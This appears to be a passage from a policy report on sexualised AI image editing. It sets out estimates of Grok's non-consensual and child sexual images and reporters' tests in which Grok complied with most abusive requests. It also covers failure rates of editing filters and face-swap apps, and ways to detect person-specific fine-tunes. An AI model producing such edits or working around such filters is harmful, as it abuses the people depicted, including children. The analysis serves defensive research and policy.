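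The first AI Forensics result is close to the Times's figure of 41% when only women are counted. Of the people in minimal attire, 81% appeared to be women, which suggests that roughly 43% of all the images showed women dressed that way. The agreement may be partly luck, because the two samples overlapped by only one day and "minimal attire" is not the same as "sexualised".

The CCDH extrapolated its larger estimates from a sample of 20,000 pictures. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of them were sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children. Chance has very little effect on an estimate based on 12,995 pictures, but 101 is few enough that sampling error alone leaves a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 for the true number of images of children, even if the CCDH judged every age correctly.

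These totals may include consensual images, because the CCDH could not establish whether the people depicted had consented or whether the original photos were already sexualised, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued*. If a model posted a swimwear photo and asked Grok to change the background, the resulting image could be among the 3 million. The totals also count images rather than people.

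A later, much smaller review gives firmer evidence about children. The Canadian Center for Child Protection used links compiled by the CCDH to find 65 cases in which Grok had made sexualised or exploitative images of children. The Indian Express' *Despite pledges from Musk, child sexual abuse material persists on X* describes the review as a spot check, so the 65 cases don't contradict the estimate of 23,000. Users had also asked Grok to alter clothed photos of children already known to the authorities as victims of sexual abuse.

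### How many of the people were private?

No one has published a reliable figure for how many of the people depicted were private individuals. Conger and colleagues write that some of the women depicted were popular influencers, musicians or actresses, while others appeared to be everyday users of X. The CCDH named Taylor Swift, Selena Gomez and Kamala Harris among the people it recognised, but analysts can name only people whose faces they know.

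The best clue comes from AI Forensics, which found public figures in 6% of all the images in its first sample and people in minimal attire in 53%. Even if every picture of a public figure was also a minimal-attire picture, about 89% of the minimal-attire pictures (47 of the 53 percentage points) would show no public figure.

Not all of these pictures showed private victims. Some may have shown invented people, users who wanted pictures of themselves, or performers with too small a following to count as public figures. The sample also ended on 1 January, just after the surge began, so the mix may have changed afterwards. Most of the real people shown were probably not famous. This fits what Cui and colleagues found on the 4chan board, where about three-quarters of requests were for non-celebrities. But the share of Grok's images that showed private people against their will is unknown.

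The source photos can be ordinary. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* describes how a user had Grok turn a selfie that a child had taken before school into a picture of her in a bikini. The picture was still on X on 15 January. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that, according to the complaint in a lawsuit by three teenagers from Tennessee, abusers used one girl's yearbook and homecoming photos. A person can appear in photos like these without being famous or even having a public account.

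### What later tests found

On X, the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January, which AI Forensics took as a sign that X had installed some safeguards. The share had fallen by the day X announced its new rule, so the earlier limit to paying users may also have contributed. On Grok's website and app, AI Forensics and the magazine WIRED found that people could still make far more explicit pictures, including full nudity and sexual acts.

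Nine reporters then tested Grok with fully clothed photos of themselves and one another for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They asked for sexually provocative or humiliating pictures, but not full nudity or explicit sex acts. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied in 45 of 55 cases (82%) between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those 45, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable. On 27 and 28 January, Grok complied in 29 of 43 cases (67%). The rate fell, but the tests were small, and xAI did not say whether it had changed anything between them.

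The reporters sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, which refused them all. They described the people in the photos as friends, colleagues or strangers, so these refusals probably didn't depend on a list of names. However, the reporters also said that the people did not consent, which made the requests easier to refuse. The test doesn't show what the three systems would do if a user didn't mention consent.

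In June, WIRED found that Grok was still hosting explicit deepfakes of prominent women, and xAI removed the links WIRED had uncovered, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Moon (2026) reported in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* that in July xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children. When Virginia and Oregon sued xAI's parent company SpaceX and its affiliates in November, X's safety team again blamed users, who it said had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards".

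## Can classifiers stop sexualised edits of real people's photos?

When someone uploads a classmate's photo to a hosted editor and asks it to undress her, the provider can run classifiers on the photo, the instruction and the finished picture before the user sees the result. None of these classifiers needs to identify her. Reuters reporters found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused sexualised edits that Grok often made, so this kind of filtering is possible. Their test was too small to show how often such a filter fails or how many harmless edits it blocks.

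### From the photo to a decision

The filter would first check whether the photo shows a real-looking person. It is much harder to establish whether that person exists. Mai and colleagues treat this as an open problem, partly because official guidance doesn't specify how closely a picture must resemble someone before that person counts as identifiable. A provider can avoid the problem by treating every photorealistic person as real. The same limits will then apply to some users who edit pictures of invented people, which is a minor drawback.

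The next check is whether the person might be under eighteen, because a sexualised edit of a minor would be CSAM. Software can only estimate age from appearance, so a cautious provider would treat many young adults as possible minors. This wouldn't affect an edit that changes the colour of a coat, because age matters here only if the edit is sexualised. Some providers also check uploads for abusive material. *Our Approach to Child Safety*, from the video generator company Runway, says that the company scans all content users provide.

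The filter then has to determine whether the instruction asks for undressing or sexualisation, which the words alone may not show. In *SafeGen-Bench*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a picture of hands beside a knife, which one instruction turns into a cooking video and another into a video of self-harm. Mai and colleagues write that nudification relies on editing operations that are harmless on their own and common in legitimate software. A classifier should therefore process the instruction together with the photo, as the editor does.

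Finally, the filter compares the finished picture with the original to see whether the edit made it more sexualised. Nudity detectors offer one way to measure this. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) uses a detector called NudeNet, which gives a probability for each of several exposed body parts. If pₖ(x) is the probability for body part k in picture x, the picture's score is the highest of these:

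s(x) = maxₖ pₖ(x)

The researchers count a picture as exposed if its score is at least 0.50. For an edit, a provider could instead compare the original x with the result y and block the result if

s(y) − s(x) > δ

where δ is a margin that the provider chooses. Suppose δ is 0.20. The classmate's street photo scores 0.03 and the version with a red coat 0.04, so the edit passes. An undressed version that scores 0.90 does not. A swimmer's holiday photo might score 0.55 before someone brightens the sky and 0.57 afterwards. It passes as well, although a fixed limit of 0.50 would have blocked it.

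A nudity score misses sexualised poses and much revealing clothing, so a provider would also need a broader measure. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark, gives an AI judge the original picture, the edited picture and the instruction. The judge bases its decision on what the edited picture shows and uses the original to work out what the edit added. *BODYBENCH* (Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues, 2026) scores edited pictures for sexualisation, naturalness and recognisability, and uses all three scores to decide whether an attempt at nudification succeeded. A provider doesn't need to consider all three, since it can block a sexualised result even if the face came out badly.

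### Three rules for refusing an edit

The provider still has to decide what to refuse. It could refuse to edit photos of famous people, refuse every edit without proof that the person pictured agreed, or refuse sexualised edits of anyone. The table applies these three rules to five requests, assuming everyone involved is an adult.

| Request | Refuse if the person is famous | Refuse without proof of consent | Refuse sexualised edits of anyone |
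|---|---|---|---|
| Give a film star a red coat | Refused | Refused unless she agreed | Allowed |
| Give the classmate a red coat | Allowed | Refused unless she agreed | Allowed |
| Undress a film star | Refused | Refused unless she agreed | Refused |
| Undress the classmate | Allowed | Refused unless she agreed | Refused |
| Make a sexualised picture of oneself | Allowed unless the user is famous | Allowed with proof | Refused |

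A rule that blocks edits of famous people's faces works like a name blocklist. It blocks even a harmless edit of a film star's photo but allows the most harmful sexualised edit of a classmate's.

In theory, requiring proof of consent would protect the classmate best. It would even cover edits that humiliate her without sexualising her, such as a picture of her in handcuffs. But a photo carries no record of what the person in it agreed to, and a user who ticks a box to say she agreed may be lying. Someone who wanted to brighten a holiday photo of five friends would need proof from all five. A provider could ask people to register their faces in advance, as OpenAI did with Sora's cameo feature, but most people in most photos would not have registered.

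Refusing sexualised edits of anyone protects a classmate as much as a film star, because the rule doesn't depend on who is in the photo. The provider therefore doesn't need a database of faces. The rule also allows ordinary edits. But it doesn't stop harmful edits that aren't sexual, such as putting someone in handcuffs, and it refuses adults who want sexualised pictures of themselves. A provider can combine this rule with others, for example by refusing sexualised edits by default and making exceptions for people who can prove consent.

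### What tests of editing services found

*Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed independent test of editing filters. The researchers paired each of 660 pictures, half of them safe, with nine instructions general enough to fit any picture, for 5,940 requests in total. Three instructions were for neutral edits, such as cropping or adjusting the brightness, three were for blurring or toning down sensitive content, and three were for harmful edits. The pictures covered 11 kinds of risk, including violence, hate and sexual content.

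The researchers sent every request to Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT Image and a hosted editor from Alibaba. They also ran the open-weight model behind Alibaba's service on their own machines. For Gemini and GPT Image, they added 200 everyday photos unrelated to any of the risks. The table shows results only for safe pictures, because the classmate's photo would count as safe.

| System and pictures | Harmful requests let through | Harmless requests refused |
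|---|---|---|
| Gemini, safe pictures on sensitive themes | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| GPT Image, safe pictures on sensitive themes | 18.5% | 7.0% |
| Gemini, everyday photos | 11.2% | 3.6% |
| GPT Image, everyday photos | 31.5% | 0.7% |

Yang and colleagues report higher wrongful refusal rates for the sensitive themes (14.0% and 11.5%) because they also count refusals to blur or tone down unsafe pictures.

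On everyday photos, GPT Image refused fewer harmless requests than Gemini but let through nearly three times as many harmful ones. Some of the resulting pictures may have been harmless, because one of the harmful instructions asked the editor to make unsafe content more prominent, and everyday photos contain none. The test recorded only whether a system returned a picture, not whether the picture was harmful. It also used models from 2025, and none of its instructions asked specifically for undressing. The test therefore shows roughly how these filters behave, but not how often they miss nudification requests.

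Gemini and GPT Image both relied mainly on the text instruction. When the instruction was harmful, refusal rates for safe and unsafe pictures differed by less than half a percentage point. When the instruction was neutral and the picture unsafe, Gemini refused 24.2% of requests and GPT Image 22.4%. GPT Image also refused one harmful instruction every time but allowed another in a third of cases, although a moderation tool had given the two the same score. Yang and colleagues suspect that it was reacting to particular words rather than to the instruction's meaning.

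Sexual pictures were the main exception. Across all nine instructions, Gemini returned an edit for 65.2% of requests with safe pictures from the sexual category, but for only 24.4% with unsafe ones. For GPT Image, the figures were 60.4% and 14.8%. The researchers say this is because developers have been building nudity classifiers for more than a decade. These classifiers don't protect the classmate when her photo is uploaded, because she is fully clothed in it. But a provider can also run them on the finished picture, where there would be sexual content to detect.

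Nudity classifiers miss some nudity and also raise false alarms. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) reports that one detector missed 21.06% of the nudity in a set of real pictures, 24.78% in pictures from LAION and 11.94% in generated pictures with clear nudity. *VisualErase* (2026) found that male torsos, covered people, suits of armour and puppets could set off the NudeNet detector.

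SafeGen-Bench tests a related problem in video. Ma and colleagues paired opening frames with text to make 392 requests in ten categories, and in many of them both the picture and the text looked harmless. One example pairs pictures of two presidential candidates with a request for a video of them hugging. Five video models, all fairly old now, received average "unsafety" scores between 17.1 and 44.5. An AI model assigned these scores based on frames from the videos, so they aren't the percentage of requests that got through. A weak model may also score low because it can't follow instructions, and the lowest-scoring model had trouble generating a video of a person dancing.

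Ma and colleagues also tested a text-only filter and an image-only filter. They report an 80% failure rate across seven categories. Sexual content was apparently not one of the seven, because the paper lists it among three categories in which the filters did well, especially the text filter. People who request sexual videos tend to state what they want. But the standard for doing well may be low, since the text filter appears to have stopped only 35% of requests in the self-harm category, another of the three.

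### Apps with no filter at all

Large providers at least have filters that researchers can test. The audit of 155 face-swap services that Mai and colleagues cite is *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* by Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), who collected 420 apps from Apple's and Google's stores. They excluded 265, mostly because the app couldn't swap a face between two uploaded pictures, no longer existed or didn't work. In each remaining app, they tried to put a clothed person's face onto a nude body four times, using a man and a woman with light skin and a man and a woman with dark skin. All the pictures were AI-generated, so none showed a real person.

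All four swaps went through in 109 apps (70%). Another 30 apps (19%) blocked all four, and 16 blocked only some. Mai and colleagues credit the remaining 30% with some kind of guardrail, but that figure includes the 16 apps that let some swaps through.

The failures are striking because the test was easy. The nude picture was one of the uploads, so an app could have passed by running an ordinary nudity detector on them, without having to analyse an instruction or check the result. Some apps displayed a warning against explicit material and then made the swap anyway.

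An app store can't find these apps by reading developers' descriptions. Daffalla and colleagues found no description that mentioned nudification. They also found no significant relationship between an app's popularity and whether it had a filter. In the podcast with DiResta and colleagues, Redmiles says reviewers need to test what an app does, but often seem to rely on the forms that developers fill in.

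App store rules may make a difference. All four swaps went through in 80% of the iPhone apps and 59% of the Android apps. Google requires apps with generative AI to block forbidden content, while Apple had no such specific rule, but the comparison can't prove that Google's rule caused the gap. In Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the apple and google stores*, Eric Zeng, one of the researchers, said that neither developers nor stores were taking the necessary precautions.

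AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) found a similar lack of filtering on a large model-sharing site. In June 2026, the group tested the models behind the site's top-ranked image-editing apps with one AI-generated picture of a person. Seven of the nine returned an undressed version, although the group did not try to get round any safeguards. Nine models and one picture are too few to estimate a rate for the whole site. In August, the group described a prototype that runs such tests automatically, which suggests the site could check apps itself.

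### Why most blocked edits may be harmless

When abuse is rare, even an accurate filter can block more harmless edits than abusive ones. Suppose a service handles 10 million edits, of which 0.5%, or 50,000, are abusive. The filter detects 95% of abusive edits and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. It catches 47,500 abusive edits and misses 2,500, but it also blocks 99,500 of the 9,950,000 harmless edits. Of the 147,000 edits it blocks, only 32% are abusive.

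More generally, let π be the share of edits that are abusive, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The share of blocks that are correct is

πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

The next table keeps π at 0.5% and changes the filter. The last two rows use the rates Yang and colleagues measured on everyday photos. Those rates come from other kinds of harmful request, so these rows are illustrations, not estimates for nudification.

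| Detection and false-alarm rates | Abuse caught | Abuse missed | Harmless edits blocked | Blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 1% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 99,500 | 32% |
| 95% and 0.1% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 9,950 | 83% |
| 88.8% and 3.6% (Gemini) | 44,400 | 5,600 | 358,200 | 11% |
| 68.5% and 0.7% (GPT Image) | 34,250 | 15,750 | 69,650 | 33% |

The result depends heavily on how common abuse is. If half of all edits were abusive, 99% of the blocks in the first row would be correct. No provider's abuse rate is known well enough to replace the assumed 0.5%, and rates can change quickly. In the sample that AI Forensics took from Grok around New Year, about half the images showed people in minimal attire.

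A filter may still be worth having even if two out of three of its blocks are mistakes. In the first row, 99% of harmless edits go through, and a user whose harmless edit is blocked loses very little. If the filter misses an edit of the classmate, the picture could affect her for years. But the provider should not ban someone or report them to the police because of a single block, since most of the people it blocks have done nothing wrong.

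The detection rate also applies to single requests, and someone determined to abuse a photo may make several. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 40% chance of at least one success. Providers can limit this by restricting accounts after repeated refusals, ideally after human review.

Using several checks catches more abuse, as long as they don't all miss the same things. In OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.0, the prompt filters would have caught 77.2% of violations and the image checks 87.3%. If their misses were unrelated, the two together would catch

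1 − (0.228 × 0.127) = 97.1%

The actual figure was 96.1%, so the two kinds of check mostly missed different cases. False alarms can add up in the same way. In OpenAI's earlier test of GPT-4o, the system wrongly refused more requests once the chat model could also refuse them.

### Consent, culture and bias

No classifier can tell from an image whether the person in it consented. Qiwei, Santo and colleagues point out that a nude self-portrait made with AI and an abusive picture may both be synthetic and differ only in consent. This is a strong objection to claims that a filter can detect NCII. It is a weaker objection to a rule against sexualised edits of anyone, because applying that rule doesn't require judging consent.

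Refusing sexualised edits of real people also stops adults from making them of themselves. Qiwei and colleagues warn that tools which can't take account of consent may stifle legitimate expression. Redmiles says that when companies respond to regulation with very broad bans, the activity sometimes moves to the parts of the internet where others have least control over it. Still, refusing these adults on a general-purpose editor seems justified, because they lose one way of making a picture, while the classmate would have no say in what someone made of her. A separate service that verified consent could give the adults another way.

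The filter also needs a definition of sexualisation, and cultures differ on what counts. Many women who wear a hijab would experience its removal from their photo as a violation, but a nudity detector doesn't count uncovered hair as nudity. SafeGen-Bench lists the removal of religious clothing under hate and discrimination, so a provider that checked only for sexual content could miss such edits.

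A provider can avoid deciding how much clothing is decent by comparing the original photo with the edited one and checking whether the edit uncovers something the person had covered. The same rule would then protect a woman in a hijab and a woman in a coat. Applied strictly, it would also stop a user from taking off a scarf or trying out a summer outfit. A provider could apply the rule strictly to religious clothing and underwear and more loosely to coats, but it would have to choose those categories itself, and some users would disagree with its choices.

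Classifiers may also block more images of women than of men. Some of NudeNet's labels apply only to women, including one for exposed breasts, so a filter that uses them can block a bare-chested woman and allow a bare-chested man. This difference comes from how the developers defined nudity and would remain even if the detector made no mistakes. Women would have more of their own beach or breastfeeding photos blocked. Comparing scores before and after an edit would reduce the problem, because the filter would no longer block an edit for nudity that was already in the original photo.

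Classifiers also miss some sexualised edits, which leaves some people with less protection. Among the 16 inconsistent apps in the face-swap audit, eight failed only on test pictures of people with dark skin, and three failed only on pictures of people with light skin. In total, the 16 apps let through 15 swaps with dark-skinned bodies and 10 with light-skinned ones. Grouped by sex, 14 of the swaps they let through had men's bodies and 11 had women's, which is consistent with detectors being more sensitive to female nudity. But the researchers used only one test pair for each group, so the lighting or pose in a picture could explain the differences. A provider could check by measuring its errors separately for each group on many pictures.

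### What providers disclose

Outsiders can rarely check any of this. Redmiles and her colleagues interviewed companies that build large image models and found them vague about which dangers their safeguards address. For example, it was unclear whether a company was concerned only with images made in its own product or also with those made in outside developers' software that uses its model. The companies were also vague about what counts as a likeness or as NCII. A miss rate means little without such definitions, because nobody can tell what the filter was supposed to catch.

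Her group examined the safeguards of large model providers in a report with the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights organisation. In July 2026, she said the report would come out soon. She said in the podcast that the report concludes that providers currently have no reliable way to prevent this kind of imagery. Most of the protections are filters on prompts and outputs, which rely on AI models that also make mistakes.

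The OpenAI figures show that a provider can publish results, but to judge how well a filter protects the classmate, outsiders would need results for edits of uploaded photos. These should include the share of sexualising requests the filter allowed and the share of harmless requests it refused, with separate figures for women, men and people with different skin tones. The provider would also have to estimate how common abuse is on its service, because the error rates alone don't show what share of blocked requests were sexualising.

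Testing is hardest for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), where a failure would be most serious. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* found that legal risk discourages AI companies from testing whether their models can produce CSAM, because a successful test could itself create illegal material. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as adult nudity or harmless pictures of children. Mai and colleagues warn that good results on these substitutes may not carry over to CSAM.

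### Models that people run at home

Anyone who runs a model at home can leave out all of these filters. In Yang and colleagues' comparison of the two Alibaba systems, the hosted service blocked 61.9% of requests that came with unsafe sexual pictures, while the open-weight model behind it returned a picture for all 5,940 requests.

The same applies to people who download a model and offer it to others. Redmiles says that, as far as she can tell from her research, nudification websites run on open-weight models that their operators have adapted. A filter on a mainstream editor can stop someone who would try only that editor, but not someone who uses one of these websites instead.

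## What can be done about models fine-tuned on one person?

People who run a model at home can also train it further on photos of one person. The resulting personal fine-tune ties that person's face to a token, a short string of characters that had little meaning in the model before.

### How a small file stores a face

Many personal fine-tunes are LoRAs, which store only a change to a model. Each layer of the model multiplies its input by a matrix W of learned weights. LoRA leaves W as it is and adds a second matrix, which it stores as the product of two thin ones:

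W + BA

If W is 3,072 by 3,072, it holds 9,437,184 numbers. At rank 16, B is 3,072 by 16 and A is 16 by 3,072, so together they hold 98,304 numbers, about 1% as many as W. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 63,288 image add-ons on a large hosting site and found that rank 16 was the most common, at 47% of the files with a readable rank.

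Africa and colleagues use a simplified case to explain what these numbers do. At rank 1, B is a single column w and A is a single row aᵀ, so the layer turns an input x into

Wx + (aᵀx)w

The product aᵀx is a number that measures how well the input matches a cue, such as the new token. The column w is what the add-on contributes when the cue is present, here the person's face. If aᵀx is 0.9 with the token and 0.01 without it, the layer adds 90 times as much of the face when someone types the token. A real add-on spreads the face over many layers and uses several pairs of a and w in each.

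The formula also shows why erasing names from the base model doesn't prevent this. Suppose a developer erases a film star's name, changing W to W′. With an add-on trained on her photos, the layer produces W′x + (aᵀx)w. Training adjusts w until the model as a whole draws her face, whatever W′ contributes. The erasure changed what the model draws for her name, but the add-on's maker can train it to respond to any token. Some researchers are trying to build models that resist further training, but they can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

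### Checks before training

Some people pay a company to train an add-on instead of training it themselves. The company receives the photos, so it can act before the model exists. It could ask for a live recording of the person in the photos, compare it with every photo, and refuse to train if the faces don't match. Someone who had only a classmate's photos would fail this check, and the company wouldn't need to know the classmate's name.

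OpenAI's cameo feature worked in a similar way, but only for videos made inside OpenAI's own product. It therefore doesn't show how well a live check would work for a service that gives customers a model file to keep. Once customers have the file, the service can't control what they combine it with. The classmate might agree to a model for holiday pictures and later find that someone had used it for sexual ones.

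A live check would also block some harmless uses, such as a family restoring pictures of a dead grandparent. It could fail if an abusive partner pressured someone into recording herself, and people who train models at home would avoid it altogether.

### Civitai's ban and the move to Hugging Face

Sites that host models can remove a file no matter where its maker trained it. Civitai's early protections for famous people included blocking prompts in its image generator that combined celebrities' names with sexual terms, according to the news site 404 Media. That filter would not have covered everyone whose likeness users wanted. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reports that users offered at least one reward for a model of a private person with no significant online presence.

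Civitai went further in 2025, under pressure from payment companies. It first stopped people from earning money from content showing real people and made such content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that the site still lost its card processor, with card payments due to stop on 23 May. That month, Civitai announced a ban on all models designed to produce the likeness of a real person. It partly attributed the ban to new AI regulations in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

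The ban applies to all real people, so in principle it protects the classmate as much as a film star. But a moderator who can recognise the star has no obvious way to tell whether an unfamiliar face belongs to a real woman or an invented one.

Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it removed the models. Users organised on the chat service Discord to save them, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that they re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face. That is about one for every seven of the 34,439 celebrity models Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. The rest may still exist, because people could have kept private copies or posted them elsewhere. Volunteers may also have saved the most popular models first.

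The ban probably still helped, because people who would download a model from a large, searchable catalogue may not bother to look for it in an archive. But it mainly helped famous women, since the public catalogue seems to have contained few models of private people.

### What people asked Hugging Face's photo editors to do

A site can also host tools that don't require a model fine-tuned on one person. Hugging Face hosts about 1.5 million "Spaces", web pages where visitors can try a model in their browser. In its July 2026 report, AI Forensics examined Spaces, including some that edit uploaded photos, but did not examine likeness add-ons.

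The group collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of task, up to 100 for each. It then had a language model look for filters in the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% checked the finished picture, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded photo. The review covered only filters in a Space's own code, so it could have missed filters that ran elsewhere.

AI Forensics put its own photo-editing Spaces online for a week to find out what visitors wanted. They looked like working tools but returned an error message instead of a picture. The group collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages, classified them with an AI model, and checked a subset by hand.

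| Type of request | Reported share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| Undressing or sexualising the person in the photo | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Sexual requests targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Showing a recognisable person | 3.6% of all requests | 39 |

Women made up 95% of the people whom users wanted to undress or sexualise. Even a perfect list of famous people would have applied to only about 39 of the 1,081 requests. The rest may not all have targeted private individuals, because AI Forensics could not tell how many of the photos showed real people rather than AI-generated ones.

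AI Forensics regards 73% as a minimum because it did not advertise its Spaces as sexual. That may be right, but the error message could also have inflated the figure. People who wanted a sexual image may have reworded the request and tried again, and the group logged no accounts or other identifiers that would reveal repeat attempts. The figure covers requests to a few Spaces in one week, not all use of Hugging Face.

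Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. AI Forensics told the company about its findings before publication and included some of the company's feedback in the report. The report doesn't describe any action Hugging Face took in response, and AI Forensics notes that the site's moderation may have changed since the audit.

### Payment firms and search engines

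Civitai's concessions show that pressure from payment firms can work quickly, although new laws and press coverage also contributed. The pressure reached at least one of the sites that Civitai's users moved to, which in July 2025 announced restrictions on depicting real celebrities.

*The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) cites reporting that sellers of sexual deepfakes took payment through Visa and Mastercard, and that Google listed deepfake services at the top of its search results. Ding and colleagues note that the National Association of Attorneys General, which represents the top legal officers of US states, has since written to payment processors and search engines.

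Card companies present their role as enforcing the law. Mastercard's *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025) says the company allows all lawful purchases but requires merchants to prevent unlawful ones, including purchases of illegal adult content. The statement was about games, but the same standard applies to other merchants. In a country whose law doesn't cover models of private people, that standard gives a card company little reason to act.

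Pressure from payment firms also affects people who have harmed nobody. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* argues that these firms have long discriminated against sexual content and sex work, though it accepts that the models on Civitai were used to cause harm. A narrower rule could cut off sites that refuse to remove non-consensual material and leave other adult sites alone.

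Neither kind of company can do much about a free file that one classmate sends another. A search engine can remove a site that sells sexual deepfakes from its results, which would make the site harder for a beginner to find. But it has no page to remove if the file exists only in a private chat.

### Screening files without making pictures

A hosting site could check each add-on before publishing it. The obvious test is to generate some pictures and look at them. But attempting to generate CSAM is unlawful in the United States and elsewhere, whatever the tester's purpose, as Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues point out in *Evaluation without Generation* (2026). Testing by hand would also be slow, given that Civitai has reported hundreds of thousands of new LoRAs trained in a single month.

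The information that comes with a file is an unreliable substitute. In the survey by Africa and colleagues, 21% of add-ons came from software that records detailed training information, and another 45% came from software that records little more than the base model, the amount of training and one trigger word. Uploaders can also write whatever they like in a description. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of a model's purpose in the model itself.

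Suriyakumar and colleagues developed Gaussian probing, which examines how an add-on changes the activity inside a model. A program loads the add-on into its base model and feeds in random noise without a prompt. The model runs through its denoising steps while the program records the activity in chosen layers, but the program never turns the result into a picture. Let H⁽ᵗ⁾(νⱼ) be the activity at step t for the noise sample νⱼ. With T steps and m samples, the average is

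Φ = (1/mT) Σⱼ Σₜ H⁽ᵗ⁾(νⱼ)

A classifier then learns which values of Φ are typical of harmful add-ons. The researchers tested this on around 1,000 add-ons from Civitai, some of them for adult content, and on CSAM add-ons that stayed with organisations authorised to hold them.

| Base model | CSAM add-ons | Missed | Miss rate still possible | Non-sexual add-ons flagged as CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
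| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 0 | up to 15% | under 1% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 0 | up to 8% | under 1% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 0 | up to 4% | 4.21% |

The fourth column is calculated from the sample sizes. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of missing none of n files is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the column gives the p at which that chance falls to 5%. The calculation assumes that the tested files resemble those people would upload. Suriyakumar and colleagues also caution that their results don't show near-perfect detection in real use.

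False alarms would be a problem. At a rate of 4.21%, a site that received 100,000 harmless add-ons would flag 4,210 of them. Its staff couldn't settle doubtful cases by generating pictures, so they would have to rely on other evidence or block harmless files.

Africa and colleagues examine the add-on's weights directly, without using the base model, a prompt or a graphics processor. For each layer, their method extracts the leading left singular vector of BA, which is the direction in which the add-on changes the output most. In the rank-1 case, this is the direction of w. The method joins the vectors from all the layers into one long vector and gives it to a classifier.

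The researchers report accuracy as AUROC. For two groups, this is the chance that the classifier scores a random file from the target group above a random file from the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The classifier scored 0.993 at separating 300 add-ons trained on AI-generated faces of children, youths and adults by age group. It scored 0.976 across 957 add-ons on seven subjects, including faces, birds and textures. Gaussian probing scored 0.986 on the same seven subjects, and combining the two methods raised the score to at least 0.993.

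The age classifier also made no confident mistakes on 627 add-ons that had nothing to do with age. It did worse when a trigger word hid what an add-on had learned, with an AUROC of 0.83 overall but still 0.96 for children. All these add-ons were harmless stand-ins, so the tests don't show that the method would find CSAM add-ons.

*What Lurks Within?* (2025) compares the errors that a fine-tuned model and its base model make in the late denoising steps. The prompt has little influence by then, so the tester doesn't need to guess the token. Mai and colleagues describe the method as measuring a model's errors on pictures of subjects the model isn't expected to know, then looking for outliers. A model that has specialised in a subject should do unusually well on pictures of it. Suriyakumar and colleagues object that the method needs a few pictures of the suspected subject, which rules it out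 for CSAM.

### Why one unknown person is harder to find

Gaussian probing and the weight-based method detect categories of content, such as child faces or adult material. A classifier learns a category from many examples, but nobody has a collection of add-ons trained on the classmate. Mai and colleagues list detecting models specialised in one individual as an open problem.

Content screening could also pass a harmful file because the file contains nothing sexual. An add-on trained on the classmate's school photos has learned only what the classmate looks like clothed. Mai and colleagues point out that a person can combine an add-on for one individual with a general editing model, and that neither may count as a generator of abusive imagery on its own.

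Searching titles and tags mostly finds models of famous people. Someone who shares a model of a film star wants other fans to find it, so they have a reason to include her name. A model of the classmate might have only her first name as its title, or no meaningful title. Even if the title included her full name, a moderator who had never heard of her would not recognize it.

If the classmate knows which add-on to suspect, she could supply ordinary photos of herself, and a site could test whether the add-on makes the model unusually accurate on them. The objection about CSAM would not apply if she is an adult and the photos are innocent, because such photos are lawful. The test might work better for her than for a star, because the base model has not already learned her face. But this is only a possibility, since the 690 models in *What Lurks Within?* covered 174 celebrities, and the rest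 covered cartoon characters, video games and films.

Mai and colleagues mention another possible approach. Researchers have partly reconstructed training pictures of a person from a LoRA's weights, which suggests that a site might match a reference photo against the weights directly. No one has yet turned this into a dependable test for a hosting site.

A site could instead look for any add-on that produces one consistent, realistic face and ask its uploader for proof of consent, without needing to know whose face it is. The weight-based method separated faces more easily than the other six subjects, so such a screen seems feasible, but Africa and colleagues did not test the method on add-ons for single individuals. The screen would also flag add-ons for invented characters, which have no real person to give consent, so the site would need another way to clear them.

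### When a victim asks for removal

If someone uploads an add-on trained on the classmate, she has to learn that it exists before she can ask the site to delete it. Friends may show her a fake picture, but she can't tell from it whether its maker used an add-on or, if so, where the file is. She won't find the file by searching for her name if the title doesn't include it. If the file has only been shared in a private group, she has no site to ask.

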